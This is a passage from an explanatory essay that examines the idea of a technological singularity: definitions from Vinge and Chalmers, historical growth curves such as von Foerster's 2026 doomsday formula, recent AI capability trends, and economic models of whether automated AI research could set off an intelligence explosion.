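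His label for Vinge is only partly right. Vinge's 1993 essay calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but a few pages later it uses the same phrase for "the intellectual runaway", which belongs to the intelligence-explosion school. If a laboratory built one mind more intelligent than any human, and neither that mind nor anyone else could ever build a better one, a singularity would have happened by the first description but not by the second.

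### Chalmers's three senses

Chalmers instead distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any process in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. This sense combines the core claim of accelerating change with a mild form of the event-horizon thesis, and it doesn't require superhuman minds. Von Neumann's remark fits it, as does *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025), which connects the term with "AI-driven technological acceleration" that may transform the human condition.

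In the moderate sense, "the singularity" means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which machines design more intelligent machines. Chalmers considers this the core sense and uses it throughout his paper. It matches Yudkowsky's third school, except that it doesn't require the explosion to be fast, so one spread over several decades would still qualify.

In the strict sense of "singularity," speed and intelligence both become infinite. Chalmers imagines machines that each need two years of their own thinking time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two years, the next takes one calendar year because its designer thinks twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years. The tenth successor would be 1,024 times as fast as the original machine and about 2.6 times as intelligent.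 It would appear about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more would have to follow in that time.

None of Yudkowsky's three schools depends on this claim. Chalmers points out that physical law would stop the process, though perhaps only at speeds and levels of intelligence far beyond ours. In 1996, Yudkowsky published a similar series of shrinking doubling times, in which computing power eventually went to infinity. Two years later he told the mailing list that the series illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation.

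The claim that the singularity has begun can therefore be modest or very strong, depending on the sense intended. In the loose sense, a few years of bewildering progress might be enough to make it true. In the moderate sense, machines would have to be designing more intelligent machines, which would then design better ones. In the strict sense, the claim is certainly false.

### Can anyone predict a smarter mind?

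The strong event-horizon claim, the boldest of the three, is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is unpredictable. The argument for it comes from chess. If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. A weaker player therefore can't reliably predict its moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post applies the same reasoning to any superhuman mind.

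The argument works for moves but not for results. A club player who couldn't guess half of Deep Blue's moves could still be almost certain that it would beat him. He could also predict that it wouldn't give away its queen for nothing. He could make these predictions because he knows that the machine's goal is to win and that it plays better than he does.

Vinge once made such a prediction, suggesting that any goal might be attainable after the singularity if people could state it and measure success. If that were true, we could predict that malaria would disappear once someone asked for it, without knowing how. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, gave examples of clear goals that nobody could ever attain, and Vinge accepted them. So we can also make some predictions from physical and mathematical limits.

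Predicting a superintelligence would be harder than the chess example suggests, though. The club player knows that IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to win, and he knows every legal move. People might be wrong about a superintelligence's goals, and it might discover possibilities that no human had thought of.

The longest argument about Vinge's concept of the singularity took place in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge was used to hearing that human-level AI was impossible, but this time critics most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

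Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish can't grasp abstract ideas. He argued that a creature with human-level understanding could learn, at least in general terms, how a higher intelligence worked, even if it took a long time. He complained that the word "unknowable" was keeping intelligent people from thinking about the subject.

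Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim, but he would defend only the mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than before. He had also come to find Hanson's picture more plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because of the enormous unconscious processing beneath it. We could imagine such a creature fairly easily, since most of our own thinking is unconscious too.

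Hal Finney, another participant, defended rough prediction with an analogy to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids them as it avoids all large animals, which helps it because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better and live off us. Finney suggested that Hanson's use of selection and evolution to reason about posthumans might be similarly simple but useful. If many minds can copy themselves and some are better at getting resources, those will become more common, whatever they think about. Economics imposes similar constraints. Two superintelligences that need the same limited supply of energy will have to trade for it, share it or fight over it.

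This sort of reasoning is limited because selection and trade both require several minds, so we could infer little from them about a single superintelligence with no rivals. Rough rules also fail without warning, as the butterfly's policy, which works against children with nets, would fail against insecticide.

Even so, the strong claim is hard to maintain in practice. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to think that any precaution would make it better or worse. But Vinge wanted people to take precautions, and wrote that we have the freedom to establish the initial conditions. He also predicted that the later world would have extremely fast networks between minds. In 1998 he said that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans would be like was a matter of life and death.

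How unpredictable the future looks also depends on who is looking. Vinge conceded on the mailing list that a person who became superhuman along the way would see a horizon that recedes as one approaches it. He kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that this would still be the same person. He wrote that one could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that the embryo can hardly be said to have reached its horizon.

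The exchange narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Most thoughtful people, he added, would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of progress. He considered Vinge's view radical because it suggested this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge had argued that faster thinking would bring faster progress, but Hanson doubted that history bore this out. Growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, he argued, but had hardly sped up in the previous century, when computers became vastly faster.

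## Do records of growth point to a singularity?

Hanson's last objection was about history. The record can support a singularity in the mathematical sense only if growth rates rise as the thing that is growing gets larger. The simplest growth equation leaves this out:

dx/dt = a·x

Here x is the quantity, t is the time in years and a is the constant growth rate. The solution is x = x0·exp(a·t), where x0 is the starting amount and exp is the exponential function. If x0 is 1 and a is 0.05, the quantity doubles about every 14 years. It reaches about 2.7 after 20 years and about 22,000 after 200, but it is finite at every date.

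A small change to the exponent produces a singularity:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), with e above zero

The growth rate is now a·x^e, so it rises with x. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

x = (x0^(−e) − a·e·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·e·x0^e), where x becomes infinite. This time is finite for any e above zero, however small. With the same starting values and e = 1, it is 20 years, and the curve is that of the hyperbolic bank account described earlier. With e = 0.1, it is 200 years.

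It is hard to tell from early data whether e is zero. After ten years, the curve with e = 0.1 has reached 1.67 and the exponential (e = 0) has reached 1.65, a gap of little more than 1%. After a hundred years, they have reached 1,024 and 148.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly and then level off as they compete for food. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois argued that people might do the opposite. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The three authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

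N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. In the notation above, e is about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before that date. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%.

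The date had a statistical margin of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was partly showmanship. The day chosen was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). He had also trained as a magician. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. For the day before doomsday, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, with a little over two square metres of land each.

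The paper offered a serious argument for trusting the curve. It calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But extended backward, the curve put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations series in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Populations are for 1 January, and the UN growth rates are for the whole year.

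| Year | Population, formula | Population, UN | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 2.99 billion | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.03 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.64 billion | 5.63 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.13 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.85 billion | 14.4% | 0.9% |

The choice of population data makes little difference, because the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026) differs from the UN's mid-year figures by less than half a percent in 1960, 2000 and 2020.

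For more than thirty years, the formula's predictions looked too low. Population growth reached 2.28% in 1963, well above the 1.6% or so that the formula gave for that year. Growth then slowed, and by 1975 it was below the formula's rate, but the population itself was still 12% ahead. Anyone watching only the total would have noticed the slowdown almost twenty years late, because that lead took so long to disappear. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population ahead even in 1994, about when current UN figures show it falling behind the formula.

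In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The economic demographer Dean Spears attributes the population boom mostly to falling death rates among children rather than to larger families. Growth slowed because death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most survive. The average number of children per woman has dropped from over five in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), and the UN expects the population to peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

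Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its omission of finite resources. Resources must limit population at some point, but they aren't why its growth departed from the curve. Harvests rose quickly while birth rates were falling, and many of the countries with the lowest birth rates are rich. The same page gives a better reason to distrust the date. A doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits the data reasonably well.

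Demographers of the time made a much more accurate forecast without the formula. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980*, a table of its successive projections, shows that in 1957 the UN expected 6.28 billion people in 2000. That was about 2% too high, whereas the formula's figure was 12% too high.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's best-known chart shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy in each year of the twentieth century. The technology changes from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bends slightly upward, which means the growth rate itself increased.

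Kurzweil explains the pattern as a series of S-curves. As Fisher and Severini describe it, he expects each technology to grow exponentially and then plateau. But engineers use earlier technologies to build new ones, and a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. He calls this "cascade of S-curves" the law of accelerating returns.

But a cascade can have almost any overall shape. Suppose each new technology raises performance a hundredfold before it levels off. If each takes twenty years, the whole series is exponential. If the first takes twenty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after forty years. If the gains shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold and then to threefold, the series starts to flatten. The law therefore depends on an assumption about technologies nobody has invented yet. A century of cheaper computing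 is decent evidence that new technologies often succeed old ones, but they don't do so for every measure of performance. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

Kurzweil extends the law far beyond computers. Another of his charts runs from the origin of life through the first human tools to the computer, and plots the time between each milestone and the next. The gaps shrink in a regular pattern, but so would the gaps in any list that covers the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the events converge on the present. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found them converging on 1500. Kurzweil tried to avoid this bias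 by combining fifteen lists from different sources, but the lists all come from modern people, who share our idea of what is important.

The computing chart doesn't have this problem with milestones, but no point on it marks a singularity. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a threshold he chose, when new machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. If computing power doubles every year, making that threshold a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by about ten years. According to Fisher and Severini, he also describes the growth of order as the purpose of technological change, but a chart of computer prices couldn't establish that purpose.

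### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, derived infinite growth in finite time from an ordinary exponential trend. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he assumed that a fixed amount of research effort doubles the computing power a dollar buys. Once machines do the research on a fixed budget, each doubling also increases the research effort, so the next doubling takes less time. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, as in Chalmers's example of a singularity in the strict sense, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

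This is the second growth equation with e = 1. Progress is exponential when measured in the machines' own time, but that time runs faster as they improve. If the improvements took effect continuously instead of in steps, progress would become infinite sooner, after about 2.9 years.

The speed of light is one limit that would stop processor speeds from doubling indefinitely. In one cycle of a processor running at a billion cycles per second, light travels about 30 centimetres, enough to cross a chip many times. After twenty doublings, it would travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre per cycle, so a signal could not reach most of the chip within a cycle. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the twentieth doubling comes two minutes before the end of the fourth year.

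Manufacturing time would slow growth much earlier. Suppose every new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however quickly the machines design it. Successive doublings then take 27, 15, 9, 6 months and so on, but never less than three. The sum of these times is infinite, and growth approaches an exponential with one doubling every three months. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but with any fixed delay, even a day, growth never becomes infinite at a finite date.

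### Tests on the world economy

One plausible economic explanation for von Foerster's curve is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 and found that, for most of history, larger populations had grown faster. An essay on the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019) used von Foerster's formula to argue that this loop was real and broke around 1960, when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. On that account, total output might still follow a hyperbola if something other than people could come up with the ideas.

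In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted an equation to estimates of the world economy's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his equation, growth depends on the current level of output and on random shocks. It could have produced a plain exponential, whereas von Foerster's equation could only produce a doomsday, with the data setting the date. The fitted curve was a hyperbola, with a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he concluded that a world economy with this history is unstable, and that another burst of growth, or a collapse, deserves to be taken seriously.

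There are two good reasons to discount the date. Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE or 1000 CE, so scholars infer the early figures largely from guesses about population and living standards. Ben Garfinkel also argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data can't distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps. In 2000, Hanson had proposed a model with similar jumps, in which output doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and then, after a fairly sudden change, in less than two decades under industry. Growth is exponential within each period, so the model gives no date at which output becomes infinite, although another jump could still come.

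The second reason is that output growth has slowed, much as population growth did after 1963. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has averaged closer to 3% since, whereas hyperbolic growth would have sped up. Tom Davidson, who reviewed the subject for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2021, noted that Roodman's model overpredicts growth in recent decades. He still thought growth of 30% a year was possible this century if AI could replace human workers generally, but that forecast depends on what AI may do rather than on the pattern of past growth.

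In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity. He asked whether computing can replace other inputs or only assist them. If it replaces them easily, firms will spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, until the whole economy improves as fast as computers do. If it doesn't, computing's share of spending will shrink as it gets cheaper, and slow-improving work such as nursing or construction will hold growth back.

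These alternatives would show up differently in the national accounts. Before a singularity, the share of information goods in spending should rise, productivity growth should speed up, and more of national income should go to the owners of capital rather than workers. Nordhaus ran seven such tests, mainly on American data, and most came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information technology in the capital stock, but so slowly that he put the threshold on the order of a century away. His data end before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about what language models might do. The tests are still good because they would show a change in the economy's direction long before total output looked unusual.

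### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

The steepest current series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, for models since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

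Hyperbolic growth would explain the shrinking doubling times, but so would a single shift around 2024 from slower to faster exponential growth, which may have happened because companies found a better way to train models to reason.

Three of the figures show how poorly the data predict the date of a singularity. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every 4.9 months over the first interval and every 3.4 months over the second. If the doubling time kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in the first half of 2029. In March 2026, however, METR changed its calculations, which cut the values of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for GPT-5 is from before the change, and taking the full 20% off it would move that date to late 2027, more than a year and a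 half earlier.

A model with an infinite time horizon would be very important, but it could still be no better than a competent professional. People can work on a project for years because they notice their mistakes and fix them. A model that did this as well as people do might complete half of the tasks at any length, and its time horizon would then have no upper limit.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, which avoids relying on one set of tasks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024. Since then the best scores have risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year, close to a straight line.

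A straight line on this index doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, because a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. If each point stood for 5% more ability, the line would represent exponential growth, but a different conversion would make the growth hyperbolic. This is Chalmers's rescaling problem again. Still, the index shows a change of pace in 2024 and no clear sign of another since, which fits two successive exponentials slightly better than one accelerating curve.

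Time horizons are measured in hours, so they don't have this problem, and a few more years of measurements could in principle show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The doubling time would stay at three or four months under a steady exponential but fall to about a month and a half by late 2027 under the hyperbola sketched above. However, METR considers its current tasks too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026.

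## Would superintelligence set off an intelligence explosion?

Machines have never designed machines on their own, so past growth is weak evidence about what would happen if they did. Good instead argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and such a machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

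Chalmers adds a step that Good left out. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it can build something more intelligent than the best machine people can build. Since people built this machine, it can build something more intelligent than itself. The same goes for its successor, and so on. But this reasoning doesn't show how large the improvements would be, and most of the later debate is about whether they would grow or shrink.

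### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turns Good's inference into an argument with three premises:

- **Equivalence.** There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension.** If there is such AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.

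"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

Chalmers has two main arguments for equivalence, the premise that people will build human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI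 within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

The case for extension depends on how people create the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

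Machine learning produced today's leading systems, so this part of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2010. Progress could still stall near the human level if the systems can learn only from human examples. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This is harder in biology, where a model may have to wait for a slow and costly experiment to find out whether it was right.

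Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Good's inference holds in both cases, since each machine designs a better one, but only the first case leads to superintelligence.

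### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles concern intelligence itself. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, though it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just there. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns might diminish, as in the example of the halving gains. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

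A correlation obstacle would arise if a self-improving ability did not also improve other important abilities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe one way this could happen in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI systems might become extremely good at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as speeding up a training program, without improving much at work that is hard to check. Self-improvement would then proceed quickly inside AI laboratories while the wider economy changed slowly.

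The defeaters are what Chalmers calls manifestation obstacles. He thinks the most likely ones are motivational, where people or machines could continue the process but choose not to. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Local opposition has had some effect, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

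### Which comes first?

In Good's version, the ultraintelligent machine sets off the explosion, whereas in Chalmers's version, something only slightly more intelligent than people sets it off and superintelligence is the result. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle start well below the human level, with a system of modest general intelligence that could improve itself. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and that nobody had implemented when Chalmers wrote.

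Recent work mostly assumes that an intelligence explosion would come before superintelligence. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI systems automated AI research and development. A system could do this while being mediocre at diplomacy, medicine and most other things, so it would not have to be a superintelligence. A superintelligence would not guarantee an explosion either, because even a brilliant designer may find each improvement much harder than the last.

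The answer also depends on what counts as an explosion. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without more people or more computer chips. Progress that became twenty times as fast and then stayed at that speed would be an explosion only by Chan and colleagues' definition.

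### A model of the loop

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because nobody has a good scale of intelligence. Economists instead ask how much better AI software gets when researchers put more work into it. The returns to research, r, are the number of times performance doubles each time the total effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles performance twice.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so work gets done twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more work than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling as a multiple of the one before:

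2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
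| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7.2 years | 26.7 years |

In all three cases, the software ends up about a thousand times as good as it was at the start. Even when r is 0.7, it keeps improving, but the feedback loop weakens with each doubling.

Chan and colleagues use a more general equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much more a larger workforce gets done at any one time, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E rises in proportion to A, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Since r is λ/β, setting λ to 1 gives the simpler formula. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, A reaches infinity in about four and a half years.

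Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 before then because software will approach physical limits. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If A grew at a rate of A × log(A), for example, its growth would be double-exponential and A would stay finite.

Ord also points out that the equation omits what he calls the generation time, the time taken by each trip round the loop. An AI system that discovers a better algorithm can't benefit from it until somebody has used it to build the next system. Like the fixed manufacturing time for chips, a minimum time for this step would keep growth finite, however large the improvements became. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can improve an existing model much faster.

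A more basic problem is that the equation doesn't describe intelligence. If A measures efficiency, then doubling A produces twice as many researchers of the same ability, and Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. A million copies of a competent researcher might be a collective superintelligence, but would not be a quality superintelligence. Ord thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

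*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability as separate kinds of progress. Greater efficiency means that each chip does more research, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the model, the tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. A laboratory with unlimited AI programmers would still have to wait for its human staff if AI couldn't choose which experiments to run.

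### Estimates of r

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three loops through which AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI systems write better algorithms and produce better training data. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

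| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to make a stock of new chips | About 65% | A further 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 10^5 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimated the chances using their own judgement, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how far each loop might increase effective computing power before it hits physical limits. They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how they do it. If the software loop proved too weak, the other two could still drive a less sudden explosion. They put the chance of acceleration at about 90% once all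 three are running together.

For software, they quote an estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues rely on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fizzle out.

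Using the averages from that analysis, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their immediate output by 2.6. That is surprisingly high, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

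The estimates of r could be too high or too low. The data come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to computing power, which would make r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, so they could have missed people in neighbouring areas whose ideas were just as important.

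### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad argues that the case for an explosion depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions". According to Harris's outline of the paper, *Summary*, Thorstad gives four reasons for doubt.

Thorstad's first reason is that ideas get harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept up with Moore's law only by spending vastly more on research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. This is good evidence against the idea that steady effort brings steady doublings, and Thorstad uses it against Bostrom's claim that a roughly constant design effort doubled computer capacity every 18 months.

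But the same figures suggest that r was high. If the pace of improvement held steady while productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. In those 43 years, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of performance, the same figure Davidson and colleagues give for computer hardware. The effort here includes equipment as well as researchers, so r for thinking alone would be lower. Still, ideas can become much harder to find without r falling below 1.

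His second objection is that progress has many components, and the slowest could hold back the rest. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model. If AI researchers reduce one process's share to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress is likely to come in temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation spreads fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks, but they admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

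Thorstad also expects physical and financial limits to slow progress. Nobody in this debate denies that limits exist, but they disagree about how far away they are. Forethought's estimate for software leaves room for a ten-trillion-fold improvement, though it is necessarily speculative. Even if the limit were a thousand times lower, there would still be room for a great deal of change.

The fourth objection is that performance rises much more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

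However, a linear gain on a test can have a much larger effect on research. Each doubling of the computing power used to train a model has added about 4.5 points to its score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is also a linear gain from exponential growth. If those 4.5 points made AI researchers more than twice as productive, they could still sustain an explosion. The argument then depends on how much each point raises researchers' productivity, which the index doesn't measure.

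Thorstad makes a stronger case against the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important, even though the difference in their abilities is fairly small. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point in history. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design the first computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold forever, because a hundred or so steps might be enough, but one example is weak evidence even for that.

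Thorstad and Chalmers also disagree less than it seems. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI would far surpass people within months or years, while Chalmers's official argument allows decades for each step after human-level AI. Someone could agree with Thorstad that a sudden explosion is unlikely and still expect a slow one.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because they do so by training models. If chips are scarce, a million new automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they would choose them more carefully or learn more from small ones.

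In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily a company can replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse. This measure is called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and automated researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. For example, if the two matter equally and σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the effective research effort if computing power stayed the same.

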